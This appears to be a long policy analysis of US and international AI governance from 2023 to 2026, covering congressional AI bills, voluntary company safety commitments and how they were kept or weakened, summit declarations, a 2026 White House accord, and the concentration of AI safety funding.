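AI bills became law at roughly the same low rate as bills in general. At the general rate, about seven would have become law instead of five. A gap that small could easily be chance, since a process that averages seven laws will produce five or fewer about a third of the time. Using the lower total for 2023 hardly changes the result.

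The count probably misses some AI provisions that became law. Stanford HAI's researchers warn that Congress often folds many small bills into one large act, such as the yearly defence authorisation, and that they count such an act only once. If ten AI bills had become law in this way, the AI rate would be 3.7 per cent. But bills on other subjects also pass inside larger acts, so the general rate is too low as well.

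The count can also overstate what Congress did about AI, because a spending act that mentions AI in passing counts as an AI law. Stanford HAI found 28 AI-related laws across 128 countries in 2023 and classed only two as fundamentally about AI.

The surge did not increase the number of AI laws Congress passed each year, although members proposed far more than before. Stanford HAI counted 23 federal AI laws passed from 2016 to 2023. All but one came before 2023, an average of about three a year. Congress then passed five in 2023 and 2024 combined, a slightly lower rate.

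The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar total, with fewer than 30 bills mentioning AI becoming law between January 2017 and May 2025. Nearly half consisted of AI provisions in spending or defence acts. None gave an agency broad powers to regulate AI, and none prohibited any use of it. The service's analysts considered the most expansive to be the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed almost two years before ChatGPT came out. It set up an office, a committee of agencies and an advisory panel to coordinate federal work on AI.

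Congress kept discussing AI after 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The fall of about a fifth from 2023 to 2025 is much smaller than one would expect if the surge had been shallow. However, the hearings covered topics ranging from health to military uses, and the share of witnesses from industry grew from 13 per cent in 2017–18 to 37 per cent in the Congress that began in 2025.

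### The texts on catastrophic risk

Most of the 400 bills had nothing to do with frontier models. Of the seven best-known texts that dealt with catastrophic risk or proposed broad duties for AI developers, five were bills and two were outlines, which Congress could not pass because they contained no legal text.

| Text | Sponsors | Duty | Enforcement | Fate in that Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
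| Nuclear-launch bill, April 2023 | Markey, Lieu, Beyer, Buck | No nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control | Ban on federal funding | No vote on the bill; a policy statement in the 2024 defence act |
| Biosecurity bill, July 2023 | Markey, Budd | Health officials assess whether AI could help create biological threats | None against companies | Not passed |
| Licensing framework, September 2023 (outline) | Blumenthal, Hawley | Developers of advanced general-purpose models need a licence | An independent oversight body, and lawsuits by people harmed | Never became a bill |
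| AI accountability bill, November 2023 | Thune, Klobuchar | Reports on "high-impact" systems; companies certify "critical-impact" ones themselves | Civil penalties | Committee approval, no floor vote |
| Letter on extreme risks, April 2024 (outline) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Developers of the largest models notify the government and need a licence before release | Left open which agency would enforce it | Led to the December bill |
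| Safety institute bill, April 2024 | Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn | Puts the institute into law | None against companies | Committee approval, no floor vote |
| Frontier review bill, December 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | A new Commerce Department office reviews frontier models before release | The office controls release | Expired after two weeks |

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that heard Sam Altman in May 2023. Altman suggested that a federal agency should license the most capable models, and four months later the two senators put licensing at the top of their framework. The framework was about a page long and did not define which models would need a licence. Hawley did not introduce a bill to test advanced models, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, until 29 September 2025. Legisletter's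 *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists two cosponsors, one from each party, and no action after the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee.

Republican Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues made a more specific proposal. In April 2024 they wrote to the four senators who had hosted the AI forums, setting out how the government might prevent AI from helping someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or launch a cyberattack. The proposal covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Romney's group introduced a bill eight months later, on 19 December. The Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and Romney retired from the Senate the same day.

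Romney, a senior politician, took up the cause and left office before anything became law, which is close to what we would expect if the attention was shallow. But his cosponsors remained in office and could have continued without him.

John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's bill got further but had less to do with frontier safety. Its strictest duties depended on how a company used an AI system, for instance to run critical infrastructure or identify people by their faces. A laboratory could have trained a dangerous model without those duties applying to it. Thune became Senate majority leader in January 2025, which gave him more influence than any other senator over which bills get a vote. Five months later, the Congressional Research Service still knew of no federal law that granted broad powers to regulate AI.

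The bill to put the safety institute into law had the best prospects, with sponsors from both parties and broad industry support. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in 2024, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), the bill was left out of that act after a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, objected. Companies that favoured the institute evidently did not press hard enough to overcome those objections. The institute still had no statute when Trump's second term began, so his administration could rename it and change its purpose without asking Congress.

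Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd's biosecurity bill would have required a health official to assess whether AI could help someone develop dangerous biological agents, and to include the findings in the national health security strategy. The bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons dealt only with the government's own conduct, so neither bill would have imposed requirements on AI companies. The defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 included a weaker version of the nuclear proposal, a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of human control over nuclear weapons.

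The failure of these five bills is weak evidence that Congress didn't care. At the general enactment rate of 1.7 per cent, five bills would produce a law in about one Congress out of twelve. Two of the five also won committee approval, which most bills never do. The bills' limited requirements are more revealing. For almost the whole two years, none of them would have required a laboratory to submit a frontier model for government review before release, although company executives and senators from both parties had publicly endorsed something similar.

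### The roadmap and the task force

The four hosts of the Senate's nine AI forums produced a roadmap in May 2024. They grouped their recommendations under eight headings, including innovation, the workforce, elections and national security. Under another heading, "safeguarding against AI risks", they encouraged committees to work out when the government should require companies to test models before release, but they did not propose such a requirement themselves. The roadmap contained no legislative text. They were more definite about money, urging Congress to raise non-military spending on AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year.

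AI falls under many committees at once. The forums were meant to get around this problem, but the roadmap returned AI to those committees less than six months before an election.

House leaders announced their own task force in February 2024, with 24 members from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was co-chair. The task force published a report that December with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. It had chapters on agriculture, small business and financial services, but none devoted to catastrophic risk or frontier models.

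The task force advised Congress to ask whether a problem was "truly new for AI" before legislating on it, and to let existing regulators handle AI in their own industries. That approach suits a tool for diagnosing illness or approving loans. But a general-purpose model belongs to no single industry before its release, so the approach left unclear who would examine a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The report also came out only weeks before the Congress ended, too late for members to act on it.

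Most of its value therefore depended on whether the people who wrote it stayed interested, and several did. On 27 April 2026, Obernolte and Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 earlier proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### The bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which supplied the detailed text that had been missing. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft provides for reports from frontier developers, compulsory outside audits, whistleblower protection and civil penalties, and would put the renamed safety institute into law using text from the bill that failed in 2024. Four other House members, two from each party,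 backed the draft's release.

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. The bill applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the largest developers would need an assessment every six months from verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. If such a risk were imminent, the commerce secretary could suspend a model.

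On the same day, Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require operators of the most expensive AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI had not released the model, and the breach began in a test, so the bill might not have applied to that attack.

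By the end of November 2026 none of these bills had become law. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee, and its two main sponsors disagreed about its effect on state laws. The June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might advance the bill without him.

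In June, the House Science Committee approved the more modest proposal, Obernolte's bill to put the renamed institute into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. In late November, Obernolte said that House Republicans hoped to pass that summer's AI bill before the new Congress met on 3 January. That bill would give the institute $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Funding set in law is one sign of durable attention, though this funding would last only three years.

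Events after 2024 largely explain when the sponsors wrote these texts. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a federal law overriding state laws. Trahan wrote that she changed her mind because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in 2026. States had also begun to regulate frontier developers, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the draft came soon after Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring independent audits. Companies that could once ignore Congress now had a reason to want a federal law, if it would spare them different rules in each state.

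Still, the 2026 proposals reused the safety institute bill and the 10^26 threshold, and the two leaders of the House task force sponsored the main ones. Don Beyer, who had backed the nuclear-launch bill in 2023, became a co-chair of a new House AI safety caucus in November 2026. In Kingdon's terms, members who missed the 2023 policy window kept some of their proposals for the next one, which new models and state laws opened.

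### Was divided government to blame?

A defender of the 118th Congress can argue that its poor record had little to do with AI. Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate and the presidency, so controversial bills needed votes from both parties. House Republicans removed their own speaker in October 2023 and took three weeks to replace him, just as the Senate forums were starting. Congress enacted fewer laws than in most recent terms, and AI bills passed at about the usual rate. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) also name the lack of consensus in Congress as the biggest obstacle to comprehensive AI legislation.

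The reply explains why few AI bills became law, but it has several weaknesses as an explanation of what happened to frontier safety. One is that the parties were not far apart on the subject. Every text in the table had sponsors from both, and Republican support for regulation was growing outside Washington. Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 local elected officials in each of 2022 and 2023, and found that support for regulating AI among Republicans rose from 43 per cent to 68 per cent.

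The same divided Congress could act quickly when enough members wanted to. In March 2024, House members introduced a bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. Biden signed it into law seven weeks later as part of a foreign aid package, even though tens of millions of Americans used the app. Members could blame a foreign adversary in that case, but people proposing tests for OpenAI's models had none to point to.

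Slow committees also don't explain why there was so little text, because a senator can introduce a bill on any working day without a committee's approval or votes from the other party. Blumenthal and Hawley had their outline ready in September 2023, with sixteen months of the Congress left. That should have been enough time to draft a bill, even though Obernolte and Trahan needed months to negotiate theirs. The Commerce Committee had approved two of the five bills by the summer of 2024, and those two then needed Senate leaders to schedule a vote or add them to a larger act.

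Divided government ended in January 2025, when Republicans took control of the presidency and both chambers. That May, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. Congress could therefore pass an enforceable law about AI when the victims were easy to picture, but it still passed nothing on frontier models. This is not a clean test of whether divided government had been the obstacle, because the new majority was also less inclined to regulate the industry.

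Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so from January 2027 they will face a Republican president. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic Senate majority at 56 to 44, four votes short of the 60 needed in practice to pass a frontier bill. Some incoming House committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. Trahan and Lieu will have much the same obstacles as the senators of 2023, but bills are already written and voters have started to ask about AI.

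## Why were the main agreements of 2023 voluntary, and were they kept?

Congress passed no rules for frontier models in 2023 or 2024, so the most ambitious limits on them were promises that companies made to governments and governments made to one another. The main promises are in four agreements made between July 2023 and May 2024, none of which sets a penalty for a breach. Companies were best at keeping the promises that required little of them. Since 2025, several companies have weakened the most demanding promise, to stop if they could not make a model safe enough.

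### Four agreements

| Agreement | Who agreed | Main promise | Deadline | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Test models for dangerous abilities, protect their weights and report their limits | None | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | The G7 governments, which invited companies to follow it | Eleven actions on risk, security and transparency | None | A voluntary questionnaire since 2025 |
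| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Identify shared risks and cooperate on policy | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and hold back models that remain too dangerous | February 2025 | Companies must explain changes publicly |

OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the eight White House commitments. The companies promised to pay outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, and have experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). The experts were to look at risks including biological and chemical weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself.

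Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. But its promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than anything then on the market, so they didn't cover a new model that was only as good as GPT-4. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

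PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments mentioned outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deceiving consumers, and a false public promise may count as deception. But it would be hard to sue over a promise as general as "advancing AI safety research."

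The White House also said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct, as Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* records. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published one in October 2023. Companies did not sign it in the way they had signed the White House pledges, so it is hard to say who could breach it. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began inviting companies to report how they applied the code.

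Governments promised little at Bletchley beyond further cooperation. The Declaration mattered mainly because the United States and China both accepted in it that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Companies made their most specific promises at the next summit, in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, lists sixteen signatories from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France, explaining what level of risk it would treat as intolerable and how it would stay below that level. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, as long as they published their reasons.

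### Why governments settled for pledges

Voluntary pledges were quicker to secure than legislation. Biden's staff met four chief executives on 4 May 2023 and had commitments from seven companies eleven weeks later, whereas the EU took 32 months to get from a proposed AI Act to a political deal. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) described the commitments as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for legislation.

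An international treaty would have been slower still. The US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds majority, and most other countries at Bletchley would have had to ratify one too. Sunak also wanted China to take part. China and the US had little reason to object to a declaration without inspections or penalties, but one of them might have refused to sign a binding text.

Scientific uncertainty was another reason, though it explains only part of what the companies left out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents that companies published after Seoul. A company that combined every rival's best practice would have scored only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk, where suitable methods may not exist yet. That uncertainty can excuse vague danger thresholds. The same company would have scored 75 per cent on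 governance, because companies can copy risk committees and audits from banking, aviation and nuclear power. Scientific uncertainty therefore doesn't explain why the median company scored just 20 per cent on governance, or why so few companies promised an internal audit.

No American law required anyone to test a frontier model, so the White House depended on the companies' consent. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, told reporters after the July meeting that the business was so competitive that "we wouldn't come together under other circumstances". The government persuaded rivals to accept the same list of commitments, but the list could include only what all of them would accept, and most of them were already doing some of it.

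### Does voluntary mean shallow?

Legal scholars call such agreements soft law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that governments often prefer soft law because it is faster, lets them keep more sovereignty and leaves room to learn. Much the same reasons applied in 2023. They apply both to governments that intend to legislate later and to those that only want to appear active, so the choice of a pledge is weak evidence of how committed a government was.

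Pledges have led to very different results in other fields. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued non-binding guidelines on warning other countries about radioactive releases. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments had adopted a binding convention based on them. American chemical companies launched a voluntary programme, Responsible Care, after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, but Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had improved their environmental performance no faster than other companies. Chernobyl gave governments a reason to make the nuclear guidelines binding, whereas Responsible Care had no outside body to punish members that did nothing.

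The White House commitments were presented as a step towards law. They were to remain in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step, but one that "must lead towards future binding regulations" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023). Some of the later pledges did lead to binding rules, since the EU and California now require certain developers to have safety frameworks.

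The commitments also stayed in place when Trump revoked Biden's executive order, as Wang and colleagues note. This is weak evidence of lasting support, because Trump had little to gain from cancelling promises he could ignore. Whether the companies kept their commitments is more informative.

### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They applied these to the 16 signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers, agreed on 76 per cent, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

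The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks on the White House's list. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

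Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. This matters for frontier safety because a thief who has the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies. Labelling AI-generated images and sound had the highest average, at 92 per cent. Half the companies got credit despite making no models that generate images or sound, and the other half averaged 84 per cent.

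These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The true rate of compliance could be higher, because only one of the eight commitments was a general promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason to keep some security measures secret. But the researchers were lenient about vague promises and gave a company credit for a step in the right direction even if it also did something contradictory.

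The scores also don't show how much the pledges changed what companies did. A company that had been red-teaming its models since 2022 got the same point as one that started because of its promise to Biden. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the apparent compliance would have happened anyway. The researchers recommend that companies report six months after making such a pledge, so that outsiders can see what changed.

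### What companies published after Seoul

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it had a deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, issued a report card days after the Paris summit began on 10 February 2025. According to the summary in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), six of the sixteen companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Meta, Mistral and xAI were among the ten that had not fully met theirs.

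By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Ten of them were among the sixteen original signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. Of the remaining six signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices, and Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing of the kind. Companies that had missed the deadline had little reason to hurry once it had passed. Of the seven companies, including later signatories, that METR had listed without a framework in March 2025, only Nvidia had published one by December.

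Some companies' safety frameworks omit part or all of the central promise they made in Seoul, which was not to develop or release a model in the extreme case. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a model's release and eight set conditions for halting its development. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered release but not development, and Cohere covered neither.

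Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The criteria also require much more than the Seoul text did, so a score of 18 per cent doesn't mean a company broke 82 per cent of its promises.

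According to the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess" whether a company had crossed its own danger thresholds, though the text left that assessment mainly to the company. But every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the level of risk it would tolerate. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody can measure, which makes it hard to show that a company has exceeded its limit.

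### Promises that companies later weakened

Some companies also loosened frameworks they had already published. In February 2025 xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. By August it was saying only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind first defined one danger level partly by whether a model could double the pace of AI research, then removed the number. It also allowed itself to release a riskier model if competitors had already raised the general level of risk. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although the Seoul text required companies to publicly explain changes to their approach.

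In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer included a promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length. The earlier promise had been weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had said that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

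The Seoul text arguably allowed this. As long as they were open about it, signatories could change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs, including the one in which they committed not to build a model that was too dangerous. A company could therefore drop the most important promise and still claim to be following the agreement.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to expert reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers' assessment appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gave no company more than a C+. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, so its standards are demanding. But Stelling and colleagues had already independently documented some of the same retreat by comparing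 the texts.

Competition is much of the reason the voluntary commitments were hard to keep. It is easy for a company to promise to stop unilaterally while dangerous models are hypothetical, but harder to do so once it has one and its rivals are about to release theirs. If every company measures its own risk against its competitors', one firm's lower standard gives the rest an excuse to lower theirs, and the voluntary agreements of 2023 and 2024 could not remove that excuse.

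### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments were meanwhile paying less attention to the danger that had prompted the pledges, as the final texts of the four summits show.

| Summit | Who endorsed the final text | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Names "catastrophic" harm from frontier models |
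| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Treats safety as one goal alongside innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Praises the earlier summits but doesn't describe the risk |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Asks for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI without singling out catastrophe |

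Seoul was in some ways a step forward from Bletchley. The leaders' text, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), was broader and less alarmed in tone. But ministers from a larger group of countries agreed to develop proposals on severe risks and discuss them before the summit in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The France summit was also the deadline for the companies.

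The governments missed their own deadline at the Paris summit. The closing statement focused on access to AI, sustainability and work. It noted the companies' voluntary commitments but not whether the companies had kept them, even though their frameworks were due during the summit.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. The American refusal fitted the Trump administration's wider turn away from safety, whereas the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The statement hardly mentioned frontier safety, so Britain's refusal to sign it doesn't show that Britain had rejected frontier safety.

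The United States signed again in New Delhi, after two summits at which the language on catastrophe had become milder. Governments can still agree widely without leaving catastrophe out, since China and the United States both signed the Bletchley text, the strongest of the four. The choice of host probably matters more than the need for wide agreement. Sunak had made extreme risk the reason for his summit, whereas France wanted investment and India wanted AI to serve development. No permanent body kept extreme risk on the agenda once the summits moved on, so its place in the final text depended on who drafted it.

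### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. It fills one page and describes four layers of control:

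- internal monitoring of models during training and use, including checks that they do not hack into other systems;
- a team inside the company that makes sure the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is again voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and none of the four layers has a deadline.

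Its content improves on the 2023 agreements where the companies were weakest. When Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies that clearly provided for board-level oversight of AI risk. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI scored zero on internal audit. If a company carried out all four layers, people other than the model's developers would check the model's safety.

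But those people would report to the company's own board. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) doesn't require an auditor to tell the government or the public about a failure. No company in Stelling and colleagues' study had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. An outsider trying to score the accord in 2028 would, like Wang and colleagues, have to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

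All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, so they had already promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders would play in checking their safety. They made a new promise in 2026 without any public account of whether they had kept the old one.

The accord makes the voluntary form of the 2023 agreements look less significant. Trump's views on regulation were very different from Biden's, yet when he had to respond to an AI incident, he also invited a few chief executives to the White House and got a pledge. American presidents can get one quickly and without Congress, whether or not they want a law to follow. The wording about what should follow is more informative. In 2023 the companies described their commitments as designed to advance a legal regime and meant them to last until regulation replaced them. In 2026 the signatories said only that, over time, "it may make sense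 to codify these steps", and Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

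## How concentrated was the money behind AI safety policy?

When governments settled for voluntary pledges, outside groups had to argue for firmer rules, and most of those groups relied on donations. More than half of the money that the main AI safety funds gave in 2023 came from Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Donors now give several times as much to AI safety as they did in 2023, but Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still supplied well over half of the money in 2025.

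### Who paid in 2023

The best public estimate comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong based on the funders' grant databases. It estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4.3 million, some of which came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's share of the $80 million total was therefore at least 57 per cent.

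The total leaves out some large sums, including the £100 million for Britain's taskforce, which meant that model testing there had public funding from the start. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, had received a cryptocurrency gift that one reader of the LessWrong post valued at $600 million. The letter, the most famous campaign of the spring, therefore probably didn't depend on Open Philanthropy.

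Funding for AI safety fell in 2023 while political attention rose. An earlier version of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists figures for 2022 that total about $117 million, including $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, which closed that November when its parent, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt. The total for 2023 was almost a third lower. Part of the fall may be an accounting effect, because Open Philanthropy often makes multi-year grants and groups could still have been spending money granted in 2022. Even so, AI safety lost its second-largest donor about a year before Biden's order and the Bletchley summit.

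### Policy or technical research?

These estimates don't separate policy work from technical research. Open Philanthropy filed both under one heading, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and many of its grants funded whole organisations.

Open Philanthropy's clearest policy money went to RAND, whose researchers advised on Biden's executive order. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, from Tuna and Moskovitz's own foundation, Good Ventures, records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend it as he liked, and chose a policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, for purposes including training, RAND's graduate school and a centre for the study of China. Together the gifts equal about a third of the $46 million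 estimate, though the LessWrong author was mainly interested in research and may have left them out.

The October gift came too late to pay for Jeff Alstott's Senate testimony in September, and neither record mentions the order. The records are good evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for policy expertise at RAND, but not that it paid for any particular clause in the order. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that its grantees had contributed to both the executive order and the British summit (Berger 2024). A funder reviewing its own year has reason to claim credit generously, but this claim was also awkward to make because reporters were already asking whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence.

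Technical grants can also shape policy. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on tests of what AI agents can do, and that the American and British governments were using some of these tests to check whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or cause pandemics.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million in technical safety grants for 2025, up from $46 million in 2024 (coincidentally also the estimate for all its AI safety grants in 2023). Technical work therefore received roughly 39 per cent of its public AI grants in 2025, which came to about $400 million. The remaining $243 million or so is only an upper limit for policy, because it also covers training, forecasting and general support.

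### Measuring the concentration

Estimates of what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026 come from grant databases, announcements and a job advertisement.

| Funder | 2025 | Share of 2025 total | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million |
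| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2% | $20 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | 2% | No estimate |
| Manifund | $6 million | 1% | $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | 1% | No estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | $24 million |
| Total | $554 million | 100% | $1.78 billion |

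Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the percentage shares. It is 10,000 when one funder provides all the money and close to zero when thousands each provide a little. For AI safety funding in 2025, the index was about 5,400. That is higher than the 1,800 above which American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated, and higher than the 5,000 that two equal funders would produce.

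The figures are partly self-reported, and they count some money twice, for example when one fund gives through another. They also omit government funding, companies' spending on their own safety teams, and unpublished grants. Coefficient Giving also directs other people's money, which made up about a fifth of its giving across all causes in 2025. If the same share of its AI grants had come from others, Tuna and Moskovitz would still have provided 58 per cent of the total.

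### What dependence on one donor can do

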